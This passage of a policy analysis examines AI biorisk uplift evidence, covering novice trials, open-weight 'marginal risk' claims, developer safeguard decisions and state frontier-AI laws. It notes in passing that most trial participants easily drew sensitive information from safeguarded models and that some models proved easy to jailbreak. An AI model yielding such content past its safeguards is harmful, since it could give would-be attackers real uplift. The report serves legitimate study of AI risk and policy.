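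Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, then wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

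This conclusion is much stronger than the one the trial was designed to test, though the word "only" makes it sound modest. Uplift is an improvement over a baseline, and both groups in the trial had a model. The trial could therefore compare Beam with Kimi K3, but not show how either group would have done with a search engine.

Reflection AI could answer that the scores were too low for a control group to matter, which is a good argument about the 20 participants but a weak one about novices in general. A plan cannot score below zero, so if Beam users average 0.4, Beam cannot have raised their average by more than 0.4. However, although none of the ten Beam users did well, a group of ten would still include no successful users about one time in 20 if about a quarter of all such novices could do well with Beam. One of the ten Kimi K3 users reached 56, which is compatible with a true share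 anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Averages and medians also hide the rare novice who succeeds, the result that matters most for safety because a biological attack needs only one capable person or group. The participant who scored 56 may have had unusual aptitude, or may have found a way of using the model that others could learn. Reflection AI cited this outlier as a reason for caution about the comparison. It was a better reason to repeat the trial with more people, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kimi K3 offers no material uplift.

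The trial also does not establish that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, as Reflection AI suggested when it reported a "slight observed relative safety advantage". Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the two models were equally helpful, at least two of those three would be Kimi K3 users half the time by chance. Any real difference might come from Beam's refusals, which people who download it can remove. The account of the trial does not mention a version of Beam without them.

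A sound, narrower claim would be that in one short exercise on paper, Beam users did no better than Kimi K3 users, and most people in both groups made no measurable progress. Combined with the benchmarks, this result reasonably supports the Limited rating, which compares Beam with other open models, but it does not support the sentence about uplift. Reflection AI wrote that it chose the virus and the type of participant "to provide the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". It treated the trial as only one piece of evidence, but a lobbyist could easily quote the uplift sentence without the qualifications around it.

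### The moving baseline

When developers compare their models with those already public, each release can become part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with Chinese models. Meta then included gpt-oss in its baseline for Code World Model. Reflection AI's baseline for Beam included both gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was also released on the grounds that it added little.

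Suppose that each release may add 10 percent to the risk from what is already public. After *n* such releases:

total risk = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

Eight releases multiply the risk by 2.14, even though every developer has kept to the limit. The usual measurements are also too coarse to detect such small steps. Wallace and colleagues reported that some of their confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, which made it hard to tell whether two models were equally capable. The last model in a series could therefore be far more capable than the first, even if each was "within noise" of the one before.

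Scores on two SecureBio tests show how much the baseline has changed. Both tests cover practical laboratory work, one with dangerous human pathogens and the other with viruses. Meta tested Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, and Reflection AI tested Beam.

| | Human pathogens | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 31% | 21–22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 39% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 48% | 41% |
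| Beam (October 2026) | 61% | 52% |

The two companies used different editions of the tests, so their scores are only roughly comparable, and higher scores do not translate directly into uplift. But the overall rise is large. On the pathogen test, the lowest score among the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison was about the same as the highest among the four in Meta's.

A release adds to the risk only if it goes beyond existing models in some way. Code World Model scored below its rivals in biology and probably added no risk there. The moving baseline is therefore an objection to using "no worse than the others" as the only test, rather than to every open release. That test sets no point at which developers would have to stop.

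Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open models to high or critical levels without any obvious jump. One way to do this is to fix the baseline at a certain date. If total risk may rise no more than 50 percent above its level on that date, four releases that each raise it by 10 percent are acceptable (a total rise of 46 percent), but a fifth is not (61 percent). Any limit on total risk can rule out a model that adds no more than earlier ones did, which its developer might think unfair. SB 1047 had dealt with gradual increases in risk in another way, by not letting developers excuse a harm on the grounds that other covered models provided the same information.

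In practice, nobody can measure the total risk from open models as a percentage. A workable ceiling would have to refer to something testers can observe, such as whether novices with the model can complete a particular task. OpenAI's High threshold is a ceiling of this kind, though the company sets it and judges its own models against it. Reflection AI's Limited rating has no such ceiling, because the company compares the model only with other open models.

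### Withholding one model

Developers can make a strong case in reply that withholding a model achieves little if people can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling, writing that models at least as strong in dangerous domains "are already downloadable" and that defenders already have to deal with them. If that is true, keeping Inkling private would have denied researchers and businesses a useful model while doing little to hinder attackers.

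The reply is even stronger against a restriction that applies only in the United States. Eight of the 12 models in Reflection AI's biology comparison came from Chinese companies, and no law in California or Washington could withdraw them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability, but open models were far behind on safety. An attacker who wants a capable model with weak safeguards therefore does not need an American company to release one.

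But two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only scores, although models might also differ in how easy they are to retrain or run and how often they invent facts. Developers compete on these qualities. Marshall reported that Reflection AI was promoting Beam as finishing tasks with less text and therefore at lower cost. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that brings advanced abilities to a desktop computer. A cheaper or more convenient model can make an existing ability available to more people even if it scores no higher.

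The reply is also a better argument for one company than for a government. Each developer can truthfully argue that its own decision makes almost no difference, even when all their decisions together make a large difference. A legislature can regulate every developer in its jurisdiction, so it should ask what would happen if all of them held back. For the United States in late 2026, the answer depends mainly on how much Chinese developers would keep releasing models anyway, and on how much they build on American ones. An uplift trial of Beam cannot measure either of these.

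The argument applies only to models that are no more capable than what is already public. A developer about to release the most capable open model cannot use it, and the baseline rises only when some developer releases such a model. Thinking Machines accepted that its approach would have to change as its models neared the frontier. It suggested releasing models in stages, beginning with monitored access for a limited group, so that defenders could prepare and the company could still withdraw access if it found misuse. It had not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

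### Open weights in the policy debates of 2025 and 2026

In their own reports, the developers used these findings to justify releases, not to oppose a particular law. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, and Meta gave its comparison as the reason for releasing Code World Model.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight releases, but it cannot have drawn on OpenAI's gpt-oss findings, directly or indirectly. The plan came out in July 2025, before OpenAI published them.

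A marginal-risk finding is a weaker argument under European law. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A developer that wanted to use a finding like Reflection AI's against the Act would therefore have to argue for changing the law. The fact that others have released similar models would be an awkward argument for that, because the same duties could apply to them.

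*Beyond the Binary*, a policy proposal published in February 2026, recommends a tiered system in which decisions about openness depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" instead of ideology or precedent. Low-risk findings would have an official role, because they would help a developer qualify for a more open release. The proposal doesn't use a finding to argue against a rule, so it isn't direct, indirect or parallel use. The quality of the evidence would matter a great deal under this system. OpenAI's tests of a retrained gpt-oss would be a serious attempt to demonstrate safety, while Reflection AI's trial with 20 novices would add little to the evidence from its benchmarks.

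Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also argues for clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. It relies on the International AI Safety Report's warning that future open models are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments. The article treats openness as valuable and warns that one serious misuse could turn the public against it. On this view, thresholds would protect open models as well as the public, so a low-risk finding for a current model would be no reason to reject thresholds.

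The Center for AI Policy's 2024 response to Llama 3.1 remains the clearest case of an advocate directly addressing one of these developers' findings, and it did so to call for a law. Meta's trial was vulnerable to this because Meta left out the numbers and the version of the model. OpenAI and Reflection AI disclosed much more, which makes their findings more useful to both sides. Opponents of restrictions can cite Beam's place among existing models, and supporters can cite the novice who scored 56 with one of those models.

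## Developers' warnings from 2025 and the state laws that followed

While developers of open-weight models compared their releases with one another, three makers of closed models stopped saying that their best systems were too weak to help an attacker much. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model under extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help someone with little expertise make a weapon of mass destruction. California's legislature was then working on SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, and the bill's sponsor used what the companies had written.

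### Three developers stop ruling out the risk

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's safety framework requires Level 3 when a model reaches that threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

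The evidence was mixed. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found substantially increased risk in parts of the route to a biological weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In a small trial of written attack plans, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, so a company looking for reassurance could have reported a pass. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to that threshold to rule out unacceptable risk.

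OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first product that the company treated as High in biology, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several seemingly minor increases could together move a model past it.

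ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on a test of virology troubleshooting. It did better on ten very hard SecureBio questions whose answers were scattered through the scientific literature, getting four right while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience a great deal, though its mistakes could still waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. None of these tests compared novices with and without the model, so OpenAI's warning depended on benchmarks and expert judgement, as many earlier assurances had. In July 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial that made this comparison. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High too, according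 to its *GPT-5*.

Google took a similar step on 1 August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's knowledge of some CBRN scenarios reached an early-warning threshold. Google needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, at which a model substantially increases a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google added safeguards in the meantime.

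Anthropic and Google both used fixed baselines rather than the moving baseline that weakens comparisons between open models. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and Google against what they could achieve without generative AI. Small gains from successive models therefore add up in the results.

The three companies said they could no longer rule out that their newest models provided uplift, which is a much weaker claim than saying that they did. None announced that its model was dangerous. Opponents of regulation could no longer cite these developers for the claim that their newest models added little, but supporters could not cite them as proof of uplift. A sceptic might also suspect the companies of using the warnings to advertise how powerful their products were. However, the warnings also brought burdens for the companies. Anthropic, for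 example, introduced more than 100 security controls and filters that it expected to block some legitimate questions.

The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* noted that OpenAI was, for the first time, calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. This argument works only for a model on the company's own servers, so when OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month, it still had to argue that the model itself was below the High threshold. Low-risk findings therefore continued for open-weight models after they had stopped for the strongest closed models.

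### From safety reports to the legislature

The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report on 17 June 2025, between Anthropic's decision and OpenAI's. In a passage on what had changed since the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They cited:

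- OpenAI's Medium risk ratings of February 2025 for CBRN, cyberattacks and autonomy, and its statement in April that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats;
- Anthropic's forecast in February that its next model might well need Level 3, and its decision in May to apply that level;
- Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

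Several of these warnings were forecasts, and OpenAI's Medium rating was below the level that triggered its strongest concern. A reader in 2024 might have found that rating reassuring, but the trend across successive reports made it look worrying. Newsom had asked for evidence of trends when he called for a "trajectory analysis".

The working group called the evidence on biological attacks, hacking and loss of control inconclusive, noted that the field had no common standard for measuring how AI adds to human abilities, and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk compared with earlier technologies such as search engines. Opponents of SB 1047 had made much the same observations to argue that the state should wait, but the group concluded that the state should consider rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements and incident reports. It endorsed no particular bill. Rishi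 Bommasani, one of the group's two lead writers, had also co-written the 2024 paper that Lofgren cited for her sentence about "little scientific evidence".

In September, while SB 53 awaited the governor's decision, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* quoted the sentence about companies' own reporting and inserted the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets. Like Lofgren in 2024, Wiener's office cited experts who had cited developers, but for the opposite purpose. It kept the experts' wording, so the claim did not become stronger in the retelling, as it had in 2024. But the press release omitted Anthropic's qualification that its safeguards were a "precautionary and provisional action", which is quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

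The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also relied on weaker evidence. Its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with chatbots took an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get instructions for making them. The committee mentioned no comparison group that had only a search engine, so the exercise does not measure uplift.

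### SB 53 and what the legislature cut

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

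The law lets the company decide what its framework contains. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. As in SB 1047, a model's output does not count if the same information is already public, but information available only from a rival's model is not treated as public.

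SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including developers' assurances that the risk is low, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The exemption would probably cover an overconfident reading of a null result from a small study, but a company that published a reassuring summary to conceal a bad result would risk a fine.

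The legislature weakened the bill considerably to meet opponents' objections. In July the same committee had added annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to its earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). It delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. By September they were gone, along with much else:

| | Earlier text | Text of September 2025 |
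|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
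| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

The computing threshold may also have excluded models the size of Claude Opus 4, even though legislators justified the law partly with reports on that model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think are not among them. Outside estimates are rough, however, and Anthropic wrote about the bill as one that would apply to it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. They also noted that it excluded DeepSeek's models, which US government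 testers had found much easier to jailbreak than American ones.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and the final version was close to California's law. It uses the same revenue and computing thresholds and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. An early draft required outside audits, but CSIS reports that they met "fierce opposition", and under the final version developers need only disclose whether they use outside evaluators. The final version also dropped the protections for whistleblowers. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

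Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
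| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Annual from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, and none of the three laws yet requires large developers to undergo an outside audit. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but none of the three laws does this.

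### Did opposition ease when the findings changed?

If low-risk findings were a main reason for opposing regulation, opposition should have eased once developers withdrew those findings. It should have eased most among the developers that issued the warnings and the groups that had called the danger remote.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but it had not been a firm opponent of such legislation before. In August 2024, after Wiener amended SB 1047, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In its letter on SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to any change in the evidence. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did, and feared that without a law, competition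 would tempt developers to cut back on safety. It did not mention the results for Claude Opus 4, which would have been its most obvious evidence.

OpenAI is a better test because it had opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, a month after its warning about ChatGPT agent, it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year earlier it had argued that the federal government should manage these risks. In September 2025 it was on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents. OpenAI's assessment of its models had changed, but it still did not want separate state rules, which is unsurprising because its 2024 letter had not relied on the risk being low.

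Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are also missing from the lists. Meta had no warning of its own to respond to, and in 2026 it was still rating its open-weight Code World Model "moderate". Andreessen Horowitz had opposed SB 1047 on grounds of cost, vagueness and constitutionality, so no biology test could affect its case. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns for national AI rules in place of separate state ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another early backer.

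In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce dismissed the threats behind SB 1047 as ones that "in no way appear to be imminent". In 2025 it wrote jointly with two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, about "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The chamber had dropped its claim of low risk but kept most of its opposition. The three groups wanted the law to be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, to specify who is responsible when someone else modifies a model, to protect trade secrets better and to give companies 60 days to correct violations. They would support SB 53 only with changes, a softer position than the chamber's 2024 request for a veto. The Consumer Technology Association, which had also sought that veto, opposed SB 53 outright.

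One letter with new co-signatories is weak evidence that the chamber changed its mind, and the chamber had also complained in 2024 that the law confused size with danger. But if low risk had been the real reason for its opposition, one would expect the opposition to fade along with that claim, and the chamber instead found enough other reasons to object.

### A lighter bill at the same time

Developers may have softened their opposition, where they did, because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. SB 53 created no new liability for harm, required no shutdown capability and did not stop any release. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A company that cared only about cost would have softened its position even if every test had still been reassuring. Perceived risk rose while the burden of the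 law fell, and either change could have reduced opposition.

Outside audits allow a fairer comparison because they were the demand that changed least. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. The July version of SB 53 delayed them until 2030 and limited them to compliance with the developer's own protocol, so the demand became milder as the developers' assessments became more worrying. If the low-risk findings had driven the resistance, audits should have been easier to pass in 2025. Instead, California's legislature removed them, and New York then did the same. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025, after all three companies' warnings, that parts of the AI industry were lobbying hard against the RAISE Act.

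Illinois provides contrary evidence, since its legislators kept an audit requirement in 2026 after further warnings from developers. But they had two enacted laws to build on and could treat the basic disclosure duties as settled. According to CSIS, heavier bills generally fail, while those close to existing industry practice pass. That pattern fits an explanation based on cost better than one based on risk findings.

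The test covers only a handful of companies and associations, and lobbying positions reflect much besides sincere belief. It is also fair only to opponents who had argued that the risk was low, and few had. The industry as a whole most likely opposed binding regulation mainly because of cost, liability and the wish for a single national rule, and used low-risk findings as a convenient supporting argument.

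### Federal preemption and the 2026 proposals

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state laws, and then dropped it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium that June. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be best, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The two companies had issued similar warnings about their models within two months of each other and still disagreed about what states should do in the meantime.

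The Trump administration has consistently pressed for federal preemption of state AI laws. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws. The administration's stated concerns were red tape and the race with China, neither of which depends on a low estimate of what models can do.

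A developer's warning did influence the administration in April 2026, but it concerned hacking rather than biology. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. The White House then considered, for the first time under Trump, a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". An order in June made the review voluntary. The warning also led to a binding directive that month, which barred foreigners from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

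Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both systems far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to the bill's breadth in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an objection that does not depend on a developer's risk report. A low-uplift finding could help opponents argue that existing models do not justify a pause, but it would not help them much, because a trial of what novices can do with a current model cannot show whether a far more capable system would be safe to build.

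## Larger trials of AI help in biology, 2025 and 2026

When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, nobody had published a large trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. Participants in the OpenAI and RAND studies had only done written tasks. A trial in which novices did laboratory work had ended in August, but its results came out in February 2026, at about the same time as a study of computer-based tasks that seemed to contradict them.

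### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

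Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which samples came from which group.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

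Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

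Only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance, and it became significant when the researchers counted just the 128 people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, without clearly helping them finish.

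The trial was large for its field but too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, which it would have missed about two times in three. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had pointed towards uplift. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large favouring the model about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot is weak evidence of how people would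 manage alone.

### What a 1.42-fold improvement means

Because so few people in the Cambridge trial finished, the researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

For a lawmaker, the interval is more important than the estimate of 1.42. If 20 of every 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all is about six in seven. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was similar, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

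A lawmaker could fairly conclude from the trial that the models of mid-2025 did not make the average novice four or five times as successful, but not that they made no difference. Researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is dangerous, so there is no accepted limit to compare the interval with. The trial is fairly reassuring to someone who would worry only about a threefold gain, but it does not rule out a doubling.

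Opponents of regulation can cite the completion rates, 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent, which were the registered measure but depend on nine people. Supporters can cite the estimate of 1.42, which draws on much more of the data but comes from an analysis the researchers chose after the completion rates turned out low. Quoting either result without its interval is misleading.

### Trials on paper and on computers

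Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and tested them on eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial.

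People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts working without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, provided scores for comparison on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models still had their safeguards, but almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them.

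The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. The same ten people produced all the written answers, and the researchers alternated the conditions for them instead of assigning them at random. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than most novices would. A few found questions from two of the tests posted online. These faults make the exact size of the effect doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fourfold difference. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, objects that even the score with AI was low, at about 17 percent correct against 5 percent without it.

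In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, and 12 also had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Mythos group averaged 0.64 and the internet-only group averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference.

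However, a good score did not make a protocol workable. The graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of them on average, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would indicate a notable capability. It also warned that a large gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

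The published results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, include experts' estimates of the time the model saved. In the report quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group, because graders have to imagine how the team would have done without the model.

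The trials with a comparison group are listed below, including the 2025 trial that contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute summarised that trial's design.

| Trial | People | Task | With AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, on Anthropic's 2025 trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan for acquiring a weapon, up to two days | 2.53 times the score |
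| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | Laboratory work, about three days per attempt | 3 of 5 succeeded at first, against 1 of 5 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; pooled estimate 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
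| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol, 16 hours | 0.64, against 0.37 |

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from expressing the results as ratios. Accuracy that starts at 5 percent without AI can rise fourfold, but when 55 percent of people can already grow cells without AI, even a perfect model could raise the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. In percentage points, the gains were similar, at about 14 for growing cells and about 12 for accuracy on the computer-based tasks. The other laboratory tasks showed much smaller gains, though, so the choice of scale explains only part of the difference.

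A written test also rewards what a language model does best, and a novice can copy a good answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory, someone has to handle the cells, notice that they look unhealthy and work out why. Participants in both groups of the Cambridge trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

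Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, along with a lack of this tacit knowledge, which many researchers treat as a barrier that AI cannot easily remove. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the Cambridge trial's chat logs and notebooks for DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did slightly worse.

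Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. By the end, only 29 were using both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the original count of 56.

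The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general. The figures also cover only people with AI, and the internet-only group did about as well at this task without any model to mislead it. Still, the reanalysis suggests that the laboratory result is likely to hold for less time, because developers release better models every few months, while manual skill improves slowly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They did not test the newer models with novices in a laboratory, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

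Written tests are also weak as a warning system because models now score too well on most of them. Epoch AI reported that most public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk had rapidly become saturated, with models close to the maximum score. A saturated test cannot distinguish a model that would help an attacker a little from one that would help a lot. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from tidy published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they test the model alone and so do not measure how much it would help a person in the laboratory.

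### Novices, experts and real attackers

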